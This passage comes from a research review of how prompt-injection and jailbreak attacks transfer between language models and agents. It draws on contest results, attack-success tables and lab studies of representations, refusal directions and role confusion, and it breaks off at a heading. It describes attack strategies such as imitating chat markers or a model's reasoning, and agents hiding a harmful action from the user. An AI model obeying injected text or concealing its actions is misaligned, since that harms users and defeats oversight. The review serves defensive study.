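| Beam | 87.6% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.6% | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| Inkling 1T | 83.5% | 43.4% | 1.1% |
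| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.3% | 32.5% | 5.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 60.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

The correlation between the first two columns is −0.31, by coincidence the same as in the IPI Arena. I calculated this from Reflection's table; the report does not give it. Without Nemotron 3 Ultra, the correlation becomes −0.84. Reflection notes that Nemotron completes few tasks, so its low ASR is partly due to the agent not acting at all, much like Llama 4 Maverick in the benchmark by Korgul and colleagues. On MirrorDyn, where Nemotron completed only 21.7% of ordinary tasks, leaving it out moves the correlation from about zero to −0.44.

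A single incompetent model is enough to hide a fairly strong relation between capability and resistance to hijacking, because an agent needs some competence before an attacker can make it do anything harmful. Among the agents in this group that could do their work, the more capable ones were usually harder to hijack. A study that mixes competent and incompetent models would find a weak correlation even if ability helped among the competent ones.

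This relationship is based on only ten models and depends heavily on the three most vulnerable. Task ability and resistance could also improve together without one causing the other, because a developer that trains a model intensively on agent tasks has both a reason to teach it to ignore planted instructions and the training environments to do so.

The table is also strong evidence against ability as the main cause. Beam, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Inkling 1T completed between 83% and 88% of ordinary tasks, but their ASRs were 3.1%, 17.9% and 43.4%. The added policy, which tells the agent to treat what it reads as data and not as instructions, cut Inkling's ASR from 43.4% to 1.1%. Inkling's size and the share of ordinary tasks it completed did not change, so it already had whatever ability it needed to resist this attack.

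Reflection used the same message in every episode, whatever the model or policy. The message came from AgentDojo, a benchmark published in 2024, so some developers may have trained on similar examples. The near-zero rates therefore show only that a model resists one familiar attack. Contestants who can rewrite their texts would do better, and the gaps between models might be quite different.

### Does more reasoning help?

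Letting a model reason longer before it answers usually raises its scores on difficult tests, so it increases capability without changing the model's size. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* cites earlier research suggesting that reasoning also makes models more robust, but calls its own evidence inconclusive. Turning reasoning on made Claude 3.7 Sonnet marginally more robust, and giving o3-mini more reasoning time made a negligible difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons, was no more robust than Gemini models that don't.

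The first two comparisons are more useful because they change a setting within one model, whereas the Gemini comparison also involves differences in training. The ART organisers suggest that extra computation helps only if the model uses it to look for signs of an attack. This is plausible, but they didn't examine what the models were reasoning about.

The later results for Kimi K2 and Claude Opus 4.8 are equally mixed. Reasoning may also give attackers something new to imitate. Imitating a model's reasoning was the most successful strategy in the IPI Arena, but Dziemian and colleagues say it is unclear whether this works equally well on models with reasoning turned on.

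### Order within a family, gaps between families

In the contest, ASR within the Claude 4.5 family fell as capability rose, from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus. Anthropic trained all three, so differences in general training practice should matter less than in comparisons between companies. But Haiku ran with reasoning on and the other two with it off, and three models would fall in the expected order by chance one time in six.

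The IPI Arena's rule that an attack must stay hidden also inflates the gap. Dziemian and colleagues report how often each model hid the harmful action after taking it. Dividing the ASR by that share gives a rough estimate of how often the model took the action at all:

| Model | ASR | Hid the action after taking it | Took the harmful action (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | 2.1% |
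| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | 3.1% |

The estimate is approximate because nine of the 41 scenarios didn't use both judges. Haiku's ASR was 2.6 times that of Opus, but it took the harmful action only about 1.5 times as often. Most of Opus's advantage came from what it told the user afterwards. This is useful because a user who learns of an unwanted payment can try to reverse it, but it is a different ability from resisting the injection.

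Amazon's two models allow a second comparison within a family. Nova 2 Lite was both more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier, even though "Lite" is a lower tier than "Premier". The newer generation seems to have mattered more than model size here. Greater capability could explain the difference in robustness, but improved training could explain it equally well.

Models from different families can have similar exam scores but very different ASRs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA, and both ran with reasoning on, but their ASRs were 8.5% and 4.8%. Part of this gap comes from the computer-use scenarios, where Gemini did worst and which Kimi was not tested on. The organisers note that Gemini would still rank as the most vulnerable model without these scenarios, though by a much smaller margin.

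Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on a model's family and training than on its raw capability. The gaps in ASR support this, since Gemini's was 17 times that of Opus, while the largest gap within the Claude family was less than threefold. But only three of the nine developers had more than one model in the contest, and Dziemian and colleagues don't estimate how much of the variation is due to family after controlling for capability. They attribute the differences between families to training recipes, which is a reasonable guess, but they don't test it.

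### Scores that developers reported in 2026

Gray Swan's later set of 1,130 stored attacks provides a more recent comparison. TechFeed reports that Anthropic developed this benchmark with Gray Swan and the UK and US government institutes. It replaced the benchmark from the ART challenge because Claude models had come close to a perfect score on the older one. Anthropic published results for its own and competitors' models in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. Schneier on Security reproduces most of the figures, and ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* adds two from the same chart, for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.5.

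| Model | Developer | Attack succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 60.5% |
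| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 60.8% |

Anthropic, the developer with the best scores, thus helped build the test and published the results. It also proposed the original IPI Arena contest. Gray Swan gave several developers the 2025 attacks on their own models, so Anthropic wasn't the only one with such data to learn from. Still, independent scores for the same models would be more convincing. For a long time, outsiders had little to compare Anthropic's scores with. VentureBeat noted in March 2026 that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 had no figures on how success rates rise under sustained attack.

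The gap between models depends on how many attempts an attacker makes. A single attempt was about 15 times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5, while a series of 15 attempts was 10 times as likely. The Decoder reports that on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. A model that looks ten times safer than another after one attempt may be only slightly safer after many.

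### Capability and developer in the 2026 scores

Within OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, the more capable variants were again harder to attack. Sol, the most capable, was the hardest and Luna the easiest. OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection gave the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average attack success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, from an August update by OpenAI.

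The two tests use different attacks and environments, which may explain the reversal. Gray Swan's set consists of stored attacks that had already worked on several models, and less capable models may be more susceptible to such attacks. In OpenAI's environments, the more capable variant may have been better at carrying out the injected instructions. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. The differences in OpenAI's figures are also small and could be partly due to chance. But the reversal means that even the ranking within a single family depends on the attacks, so the neat order of the Claude 4.5 models in 2025 may not be a general rule.

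The difference between capability and robustness is clearer among Anthropic's recent models, where the record on Gray Swan's benchmark passed to the newest model each time, whether or not it was the most capable. Claude Mythos 5 had Anthropic's best result so far when it came out in June. Opus 5 did better in July, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states that it is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose robustness Anthropic treats as equivalent to that of Mythos 5. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the same benchmark.

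The 0.6-point gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is small, though, and could come from slightly different behaviour in a single scenario. The benchmark has only 28 scenarios, so if they count equally, a model that was hijacked every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 3.6%, more than either model did. The drop from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 is more convincing, although it too could reflect only a few scenarios.

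OpenAI's results over the same period show that a newer and more capable model isn't always more robust. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0%, almost the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.5, which scored 20.8%.

On this benchmark, hijacking rates differ more between developers than between most models from the same developer, so a model's developer predicts its rate better than its place in that developer's range does. Sonnet 5 is less capable than Anthropic's Opus and Mythos models, but its 5.9% rate is less than a third of the rate for OpenAI's strongest variant.

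A developer's ranking can change quickly, however. In the 2025 replays, xAI's Grok 4 was among the more robust models, behind the Claude family and alongside the GPT models. By July 2026, Grok 4.5 had the highest rate in the table, three times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of the change is uncertain because the attacks are different and the Grok 4.5 figure comes from a blog's reading of a chart. But if the ranking is even roughly right, a developer's record with one generation of models is not a safe basis for trusting the next.

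## What do controlled experiments show about why attacks carry over?

The contests can't show why attacks carry over, because any two models in them differ in training data, size and safety training all at once. Laboratory studies can change one of these factors and hold the others fixed. Most of these studies need access to a model's internal workings, so they use open-weight models, which are usually much smaller than the commercial ones. They also test jailbreaks more often than injections, and many use strings that a program found by search instead of text that a person wrote.

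### An older idea from image recognition

Transfer puzzled researchers before chatbots existed. A change to a photograph that is too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel it, and the same change often fools other classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) traces this to patterns that help predict the right label but that a slight change can reverse. Different models tend to learn similar fragile patterns, so an attack that exploits one of them can work on every model that relies on it. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati et al., 2025) also lists rival explanations, which put more weight on the models' complexity or on whether they respond similarly to small input changes.

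An official tone might be an agent's equivalent of a fragile feature. In most of the text a model learns from, official-sounding instructions come from people entitled to give them, so the tone is useful evidence of authority, but anyone can imitate it. This is only an analogy, because people couldn't see the attacks on image classifiers but can read and understand most injections.

### Changing the text or changing the internal state

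A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which its layers transform one after another. The numbers at a given layer are the model's representation of the text. Someone with a copy of the model can change these numbers directly, without finding any words that would produce them. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that whether an attack can transfer depends largely on whether it changes the input or the representation. In their account, attacks on the input can work on other models, while attacks on the representation can't unless the two models' representations line up.

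A made-up example with two tiny networks shows why. For some input, network A stores (3, 1) and outputs the first number. Network B always stores A's numbers in reverse order, here (1, 3), and outputs the second, so the two networks give the same output for every input. If a new input makes A store (8, 1), B stores (1, 8), and both output 8. But if an attacker keeps the original input and directly adds 5 to the first stored number in each network, A outputs 8 and B still outputs 3.

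Gupta and colleagues prove a general version. The first network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the representation of the input x and w is the set of weights that reads it out. The second stores Q⁻¹φ(x), for some invertible matrix Q, and reads it with Qᵀw, so its output is the same for every input. Adding a change δ to the stored numbers shifts the two outputs by different amounts:

first network: w · δ

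second network: w · (Qδ)

Suppose Q is a random rotation and δ is the change of a given size that most harms the first network. The size of δ's effect on the second network is then typically √(2 / πH) times its effect on the first, where H is the number of values in the representation. With 4,000 values this is about 1.3%, and δ is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

The experiments mostly followed this prediction. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Altered images that fooled one classifier fooled the others about as often, but alterations to an inner layer rarely carried over. They also optimised 80 lists of numbers that enter a language model in place of words. These broke the model they were made for but mostly had no effect on other models of the same width. They did carry over among 13 versions of a 3-billion-parameter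 Llama 3 model that the researchers had fine-tuned on three datasets. The similarity between these versions' representations was above 0.9, on a scale where 1 means that two representations point the same way, while the similarity between independently developed models was below 0.05.

Human-written injections are always part of the input, so they avoid the obstacle that stops attacks on a model's internal state. That explains why they can transfer, but not how often. The proof covers models that compute exactly the same function, and models from different developers don't. When Gupta and colleagues optimised text strings on pairs of models that process both images and text, the success rate of a single string could range from 0 to 100% across the 14 other models. The contest attacks on Qwen that almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 were also ordinary text.

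Gupta and colleagues also warn that real networks can differ by more than a rotation. Their attacks on the internal state of language models were unstable, with success on the source model varying a lot between random seeds.

### Do models that represent prompts alike break alike?

If text is what the models have in common, transfer should depend on how similarly two models interpret it. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using 20 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

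To measure how similar two models were, they ran 10,000 harmless instructions through each one. Using harmless instructions keeps the measure separate from the models' training to refuse. For every instruction, they listed the 100 others whose representations lay closest to it in each model. Each pairing of an instruction with one of its neighbours counts as a link, and the similarity of two models is the number of links found in both, divided by the number found in at least one. If two models shared 50 of the 100 neighbours for every instruction, there would be 150 different links per instruction, and the similarity would be 50/150, or 0.33. Values above 0.5 were rare.

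The attacks came from a public benchmark of 10,329 prompts, which pairs each of 33 jailbreak strategies with each of 313 harmful requests. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and a language model scored each answer from 0 (safe or useless) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). An attack's strength on the source model was its average score over the ten answers. An attack succeeded on the target model if at least one of the ten answers scored 0.5 or higher.

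Angell and colleagues then calculated how well an attack's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target model. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack that beat the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen attack that failed. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC, while dissimilar pairs ranged from low to high. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the AUROC rose more steadily with similarity.

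The evidence for that steadier trend is thin. It comes from six models, which form only 15 pairs, and three of the six are Llama models of the same size. Angell and colleagues also measured similarity at the layer 80% of the way through each model because that layer predicted transfer best, which probably makes the relation look stronger than it is. A high AUROC doesn't mean that most attacks transfer. If only the strongest attacks on a weak model also worked on a tough one, the AUROC would be high even though the tough model resisted most attacks.

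A more recent study, *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026), found that greater similarity predicts more transfer only between models in the same family. It compared models from three families using four measures of similarity. Within families, the rank correlation between similarity and the success of transferred attacks was positive on every measure, from 0.57 to 0.91. Between families, it was negative on every measure, from −0.30 to −0.69, so attacks tended to transfer less successfully between more similar models.

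Similarity between models is least useful for predicting whether attacks transfer when the models come from different developers, and the contests mostly compare such models. One possible reason is that attacks from almost any source succeed against a poorly defended model, so differences in resistance could outweigh similarity when models belong to different families. The choice of similarity measure also matters, since Gupta and colleagues found independently developed models that scored as high as 0.99 on one common measure and below 0.05 on another.

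The link between a model's internal representations and attack transfer looks solid within a model family. *One Leak Away* (2025) examines models fine-tuned from the chat version of Llama 2 7B. A classifier that used only the original model's representation of a jailbreak predicted with about 75% accuracy whether the jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned version left out of the classifier's training.

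### Raising and lowering similarity on purpose

Two models could be similar and share weaknesses because of some third factor, such as a common developer. Angell and colleagues therefore raised similarity directly through distillation, training a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers. They did this three times across model families, for example by training Qwen 2.5 14B on the answers of Gemma 2 27B. The students trained on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and none of its answers to harmful ones. They also trained on their own earlier refusals to keep them from forgetting how to refuse.

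Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 between Qwen and Gemma, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher. This held for both the benchmark's existing attacks and new ones that a program optimised on the student. This is the best evidence that similarity contributes to transfer, because the researchers changed the similarity themselves.

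But distillation may have changed more than the student's similarity to the teacher. The comparison covers only attacks that are strong on the student, and training can change which attacks those are. If training made the student harder to break, the attacks that still worked on it would be stronger and would transfer better for that reason alone. Training a student to imitate an unrelated third model would show whether the gain in transfer is specific to the teacher.

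Wertheizer and colleagues instead trained five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to represent harmful prompts differently from another model. On Mistral 7B, the success rate of attacks made for 19 other models fell from 36% to about 1%.

This doesn't prove that similarity causes transfer, because the training also pushed each model towards refusing harmful requests. When they removed the part that lowers similarity and kept the rest, transferred attacks on Mistral succeeded 0% of the time. However, the model's refusal rate on harmless requests rose by 32 percentage points from before training, compared with 4 points for the full method. Refusal training was therefore enough to stop these attacks, and lowering similarity mainly kept the model usable. Lowering similarity by itself also brought the attack success rate close to zero, but it damaged ordinary answers, so the attacks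 may have failed because the model was writing gibberish.

The defence also had mixed results against attacks written in natural language, which are closer to what contestants write. One automated method reframes a request in ordinary words, and its success rate fell from 50% to 42% on Llama 3 and did not fall on Mistral. The success rate of another method that rewrites requests fell by 50 percentage points on Llama 3.

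### What a strong attack does inside a model

Angell and colleagues found that whether an attack carries over depends on its strength as well as the models' similarity. To find out what makes an attack strong, Ball and colleagues studied suffixes, short nonsensical strings that a program optimises to make a model answer a harmful question. For each of four open models (Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B), they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions, then tried every suffix on the other 99 questions.

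Their analysis relies on the refusal direction, which earlier research by Arditi and colleagues (2024) identified. It is the difference between two averages:

refusal direction = average representation of harmful prompts − average representation of harmless prompts

Adding the refusal direction to a model's internal state makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones. Ball and colleagues measured how far each suffix moved a prompt's representation against this direction (the "suffix push"), how far it moved the representation in other directions, and how closely the original question aligned with the refusal direction.

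The push was the best predictor on three of the four models, but on Vicuna the question's own alignment with refusal mattered more. The table shows how much the odds of success rise when the push grows by one standard deviation and the other measures stay at their averages. The figures are converted from the coefficients that Ball and colleagues report. The last column gives the share of the variation in success that the measured properties together explain.

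| Suffixes tried on | Odds of success multiplied by | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37 | 59% |
| Vicuna 13B | 32 | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 21 | 69% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, with suffixes made for Llama 3.2 | 4 | 35% |

The similarity in meaning between two questions explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix for one also worked on the other. An attack that pushes a model far from refusal seems to be general in some way, which would help explain why an attack's strength on one model predicts its success on another.

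Suffixes made for Llama 3.2, which is harder to break, worked on Qwen more often than the reverse. So the one-way pattern also appears when no contestant can copy attacks between models, although a difference in attack success rates between the two models would produce some asymmetry by itself. Suffixes made for Qwen worked on Llama 3.2 so rarely that no predictor in the regression was significant.

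Ball and colleagues also tested whether changing these properties changes attack success, and found much smaller effects than the regressions suggest. They reworded questions to vary their alignment with refusal. This alignment correlated with attack success in the expected direction, but only weakly, at −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, or about 1% and 3% of the variation. When they made the search on Llama 3.2 favour suffixes with a larger push, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings and fell below 1.4% at the most extreme ones. The push therefore has some effect on success, but much of the correlation between them may arise because successful attacks of any kind leave the model in a state far from refusal.

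### How much belongs to a single training run?

The language-model experiments so far all use existing models or fine-tuned versions of them. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. They used 75 models with 1 billion parameters each, three for each of 25 sets of pretraining data. The three differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models.

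Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each. For each prompt, the researchers compared the share of each model's answers that weren't refusals. They called a prompt reliable on a model if that share was at least 90%.

| What two models have in common besides safety training | Correlation across prompts | Reliable prompt on one is also reliable on the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
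| The same data, but a different run | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Which jailbreaks worked changed much more with a new run on the same data than with a new dataset. The best of 91 jailbreak templates against one model was also the best against a model from another run on the same data only 27% of the time, compared with 67% when only the order of the safety examples changed. The templates are labelled as human jailbreaks in the benchmark, so they are closer to contest attacks than machine-made suffixes are.

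Even between models that share neither a run nor a dataset, the rankings were mostly the same (a correlation of 0.779), largely because some templates are strong and some requests are easy across models. When Chang and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each template and each request, the gap between the first two rows of the table widened from 0.210 to 0.525 on the prompts where they could do this. So an attack's success seems to depend on both a general strength that carries over to almost any model and a particular fit with one training run that doesn't carry over.

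This matches the contest results fairly well. A common scale of strength would explain why attacks that succeed on the most resistant model work on nearly all the others, and the fit between particular attacks and models would explain why transfer to that model falls short of what a single scale predicts. But all 150 models in this experiment have the same design and size and learned to refuse in the same way, so the 0.779 probably overstates how much separately developed models would agree. The automated judge also missed many refusals. It put the average rate of non-refusal at 53%, which an audit lowered to 28%, and the researchers' own labels on four of the models showed the same kind of gap.

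The weak effect of the dataset is surprising, because Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that models trained on overlapping data represent their inputs more similarly. Both findings can be true if the overall similarity between models' representations doesn't determine which particular attacks work.

### From jailbreaks to injections

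Many injections, such as the one that hides the dentist's note, involve actions that the model hasn't learned to refuse, so the refusal direction is unlikely to explain why they work. It may matter for injections involving actions that the model would refuse even if its user requested them.

Chat models receive text with markers that show whether a passage comes from, say, the user or the model's own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tests whether models rely on these markers. The researchers placed identical passages of web text inside each of five kinds of marker and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's internal representation which marker was present. Since the text was the same every time, the probes could learn only the effect of the marker. When applied to injections, the probes showed that a model internally represents injected text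 as coming from the speaker the text imitates, whatever its marker.

This would explain why imitating the model's own reasoning was the most successful strategy in the IPI Arena. It also suggests how human-written injections could transfer even when there is no refusal to overcome. If models from several developers learn to recognise a speaker partly by style, the same imitation could mislead all of them.

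A signal can be detectable inside a model without controlling what the model does. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested for control in agents by editing their internal state and checking whether the next action changed. Probes could still tell instructions from data when the content and format changed. Edits based on the difference between hijacked and unhijacked runs reduced attacks when applied at the injected text or just before the agent acted, but had little effect at random positions. Edits that worked for one input channel also worked poorly for others. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) likewise traces control over compliance with injections to a small part of the model's later layers.

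The poor transfer between channels suggests that even one model may have no single internal switch for injection. This fits Jain and colleagues' earlier finding that the same added instruction stopped attacks based on false authority but not those that extracted a secret. The poor transfer is weaker evidence about whether the attack texts themselves transfer, because these edits act on the representation, where Gupta and colleagues would expect poor transfer anyway.

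### What this means for closed agents

The argument about input and representation applies best to commercial agents, because it doesn't depend on harmful content or on who wrote the attack. Attack strength probably matters for these agents too. Researchers could test this without access to a model's internals by rerunning each stored contest attack ten times on its source model and checking whether the stronger attacks also transfer better to other developers' models.

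Similarity is harder to apply because outsiders can't measure the representations of closed models. Even if they could, Wertheizer and colleagues' results suggest that similarity would be a poor guide to transfer across developers. The benchmark by Korgul and colleagues comes closest to a controlled experiment on commercial agents, but it holds only the attack texts constant. It can show that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 fail on the same injections, but not whether the cause is similar representations of those texts, the same learned cues about authority, or a lack of defence against strong attacks.

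## Which training practices could make models fail alike, or differ?

Developers of commercial models publish only some details of their training, so outsiders can't change one practice and test whether an attack still transfers. But developers have many practices in common. They train models to follow instructions in a single stream of text, use markers to separate the speakers in a conversation, collect much of the same web text, sometimes train on other models' answers, and harden their models against similar attacks. Any of these practices could give models from different developers the same weakness, and different practices should produce different patterns in the transfer matrix.

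Most of the variation in that matrix probably comes from two things: attacks on some source models are strong everywhere, and some target models are easy to beat with anything. To look for common causes, researchers have to remove both effects. One way is to write

log-odds of transfer from A to B = strength of A's attacks + susceptibility of B + pair term

where the log-odds of a rate p is ln(p / (1 − p)). The pair term is positive if A's attacks work on B more often than their strength and B's susceptibility predict. If the prediction is 20% and the observed rate is 40%, the pair term is ln(0.4 / 0.6) − ln(0.2 / 0.8), or about 1. A weakness that every model has leaves the pair terms at zero. A weakness that only a few models share makes the terms between those models positive.

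| Possible cause | Where it predicts positive pair terms |
|---|---|
| Models read instructions and data in one stream | Nowhere, because all the models do this |
| Similar role markers and reasoning formats | Between models with the same format, for attacks that imitate it |
| Overlapping web data | Between models with unusually similar training text |
| Training on another model's outputs | Between a model and the one it learned from, whoever built them |
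| Common safety data and methods | Between models whose developers trained against the same attacks |

Dziemian and colleagues didn't fit a model like this to the IPI Arena results. Their matrix has 182 cells, excluding the reruns, which would be enough to estimate the strengths and susceptibilities. But only 12 of those cells pair models from the same developer, so even a developer effect would be hard to measure precisely.

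### Instructions and data in one stream

An AI agent reads its operator's rules, its user's request and the web pages it retrieves as one sequence of text, and developers train the model to carry out requests in that text. If almost every request in the training examples is legitimate, training does little to teach the model to check where a request came from. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a paper from OpenAI, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue that one of the main weaknesses behind prompt injection is that models often give the operator's rules the same priority as text from strangers.

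The IPI Arena's organisers and CAISI both raise this as a possible reason why some attacks work on many models, but neither tested it. Better evidence comes from a paper about a defence, *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), which compared models on several injection benchmarks. In SEP, the injection is an extra instruction inside the data for an ordinary task. In AgentDojo, it is meant to make an agent misuse its tools.

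| Model | Developer | Followed the injection in SEP | Followed it in AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 99.7% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Alibaba | 98.9% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 76.9% | 27.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 74.6% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 52.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 37.4% | 20.4% |

Chen and colleagues warn that the commercial models aren't strictly comparable with the open ones, since they may have additional defences. Still, GPT-5 almost never misused a tool in AgentDojo but followed the stray instruction in about half of the SEP cases. One explanation is that all developers start with a model that follows instructions wherever they appear, then train this behaviour away mainly in agent tasks, where it does the most damage.

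*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, found a similar split. Attackers who could revise their injections up to 64 times got Claude Sonnet 5 to change its answer to the user in 41% of tasks with that goal, and to change something in an application in 8% of tasks with that goal. The rates were 81% and 29% for GPT-5.5, and 97% and 84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The three models were more alike when the injection affected only what the agent wrote.

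A shared tendency to obey stray instructions would explain why every model can fail, but not why a particular attack works on Haiku and not Opus. It also doesn't predict the differences in the table. GPT-4o was the most resistant of the six models in SEP but one of the least resistant in AgentDojo.

### Imitated markers and reasoning

Well-written software keeps outside text from containing the real markers that separate speakers in a chat, but an attacker can still write text that resembles them.

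Imitating chat markers works on models from several developers. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models on 420 pairs, each with a user's task and an injected task. They compared a plain injection, which tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions, with one that imitates chat markers.

| Model | Developer | Plain injection succeeded | Imitated markers succeeded |
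|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Alibaba | 25.2% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Alibaba | 0.0% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 7.6% | 30.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI | 42.9% | 46.4% |

Qwen3.6-27B resisted every plain injection but still failed a third of the time when the attacker imitated markers. The developers all use markers, but the markers differ, so an imitation of one developer's format may be meaningless to another developer's model. If models respond to the exact format, attacks should transfer best between models that use the same one. The experiments on role confusion suggest instead that models respond to anything that looks like a boundary or sounds like a trusted speaker, in which case transfer should be broad.

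The contest results don't settle which explanation is right. Fake markers were among the best strategies against both OpenAI's models and Claude, which favours the broader explanation. Imitated reasoning no longer ranked first when the organisers replayed attacks on other models, which slightly favours the narrower one. Replaying the same injections with only the format changed would distinguish between the two explanations.

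Some defences put the label somewhere an attacker can't write. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) compares ordinary markers with methods that label text inside the model by its level of authority. One adds a learned signal to the numbers that represent each piece of text, so the label covers the whole passage and not just its start. Developers who adopt different labelling methods may produce models that confuse speakers in different ways.

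### Web text and other models' answers

Web pages contain many official notices, installation guides and error messages, and most of them are genuine. A model trained on these pages could reasonably learn to trust text written in that style, and so could models from every other developer that trains on the public web.

The pretraining experiment by Chang and colleagues suggests that the choice of dataset matters little. But comparing datasets can't detect a habit that models learned from all 25 of them, because every model would have it. Web data could therefore, like instruction training, give all models a common weakness without making any two of them especially similar.

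Training on another model's answers should be easier to detect because it links specific models. The best evidence is a distillation experiment by Angell and colleagues, in which jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher after distillation. Developers rarely disclose whose answers they train on, so outsiders can't tell which models in the contests are teachers and which are students.

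Training models on other models' answers is common enough in open research to affect defences. *SecAlign* (2024), a method for training models to resist injections, used a public dataset whose answers came from text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model. Chen and colleagues later repeated this kind of training on Llama 3.3 70B with answers from three different models.

| Source of the answers | Injection succeeded in SEP | Injection succeeded in AgentDojo | Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed |
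|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B itself | 4.0% | 1.9% | 84.5% |
| text-davinci-003 | 3.4% | 0.0% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5 | 36.2% | 7.7% | 57.7% |

Llama was much less robust when trained on GPT-5's answers than when trained on its own. It can't have inherited a weakness to injections from GPT-5, because GPT-5 wrote its answers without seeing any attack. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to style, with part of the training going towards making Llama write like another model. So training on another model's answers can weaken a defence without making the two models fail on the same attacks. Researchers could test for inheritance by checking whether attacks that beat the GPT-5-trained Llama work unusually well on GPT-5, compared with attacks that beat the Llama trained on its own answers.

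### Safety training against the same attacks

If developers train their models against the same collection of attacks, the models should resist the same texts and remain vulnerable to the same attacks missing from the collection. He and colleagues describe a common industry routine in which an automated attacker searches for injections that work and the developer trains the model to resist them. They cite descriptions from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft.

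The results in *BrowseSafe++* fit this explanation. Its original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks against each of the seven agents, so the agents looked almost equally safe. Once the attacker could revise the injections, success rates ranged from 31% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95% for the weakest agent. Every developer may have trained against attacks like the original injections, or those injections may simply be weak.

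In the IPI Arena, attacks on coding agents succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 4.8% for agents that call other tools. The organisers built the coding scenarios from real transcripts of coding tools, and suggest that these transcripts resemble the models' safety training data. If so, several developers have trained their models to be cautious in the same settings. The coding tasks may also have been harder to attack for unrelated reasons.

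The contests provide no strong evidence for any of these five causes. The most plausible ones apply to nearly every model, so they can help explain why attacks transfer between different developers' models. The large differences between model families must come from what developers do differently, and the main candidate is training aimed specifically at prompt injection.

### Teaching models whose instructions count

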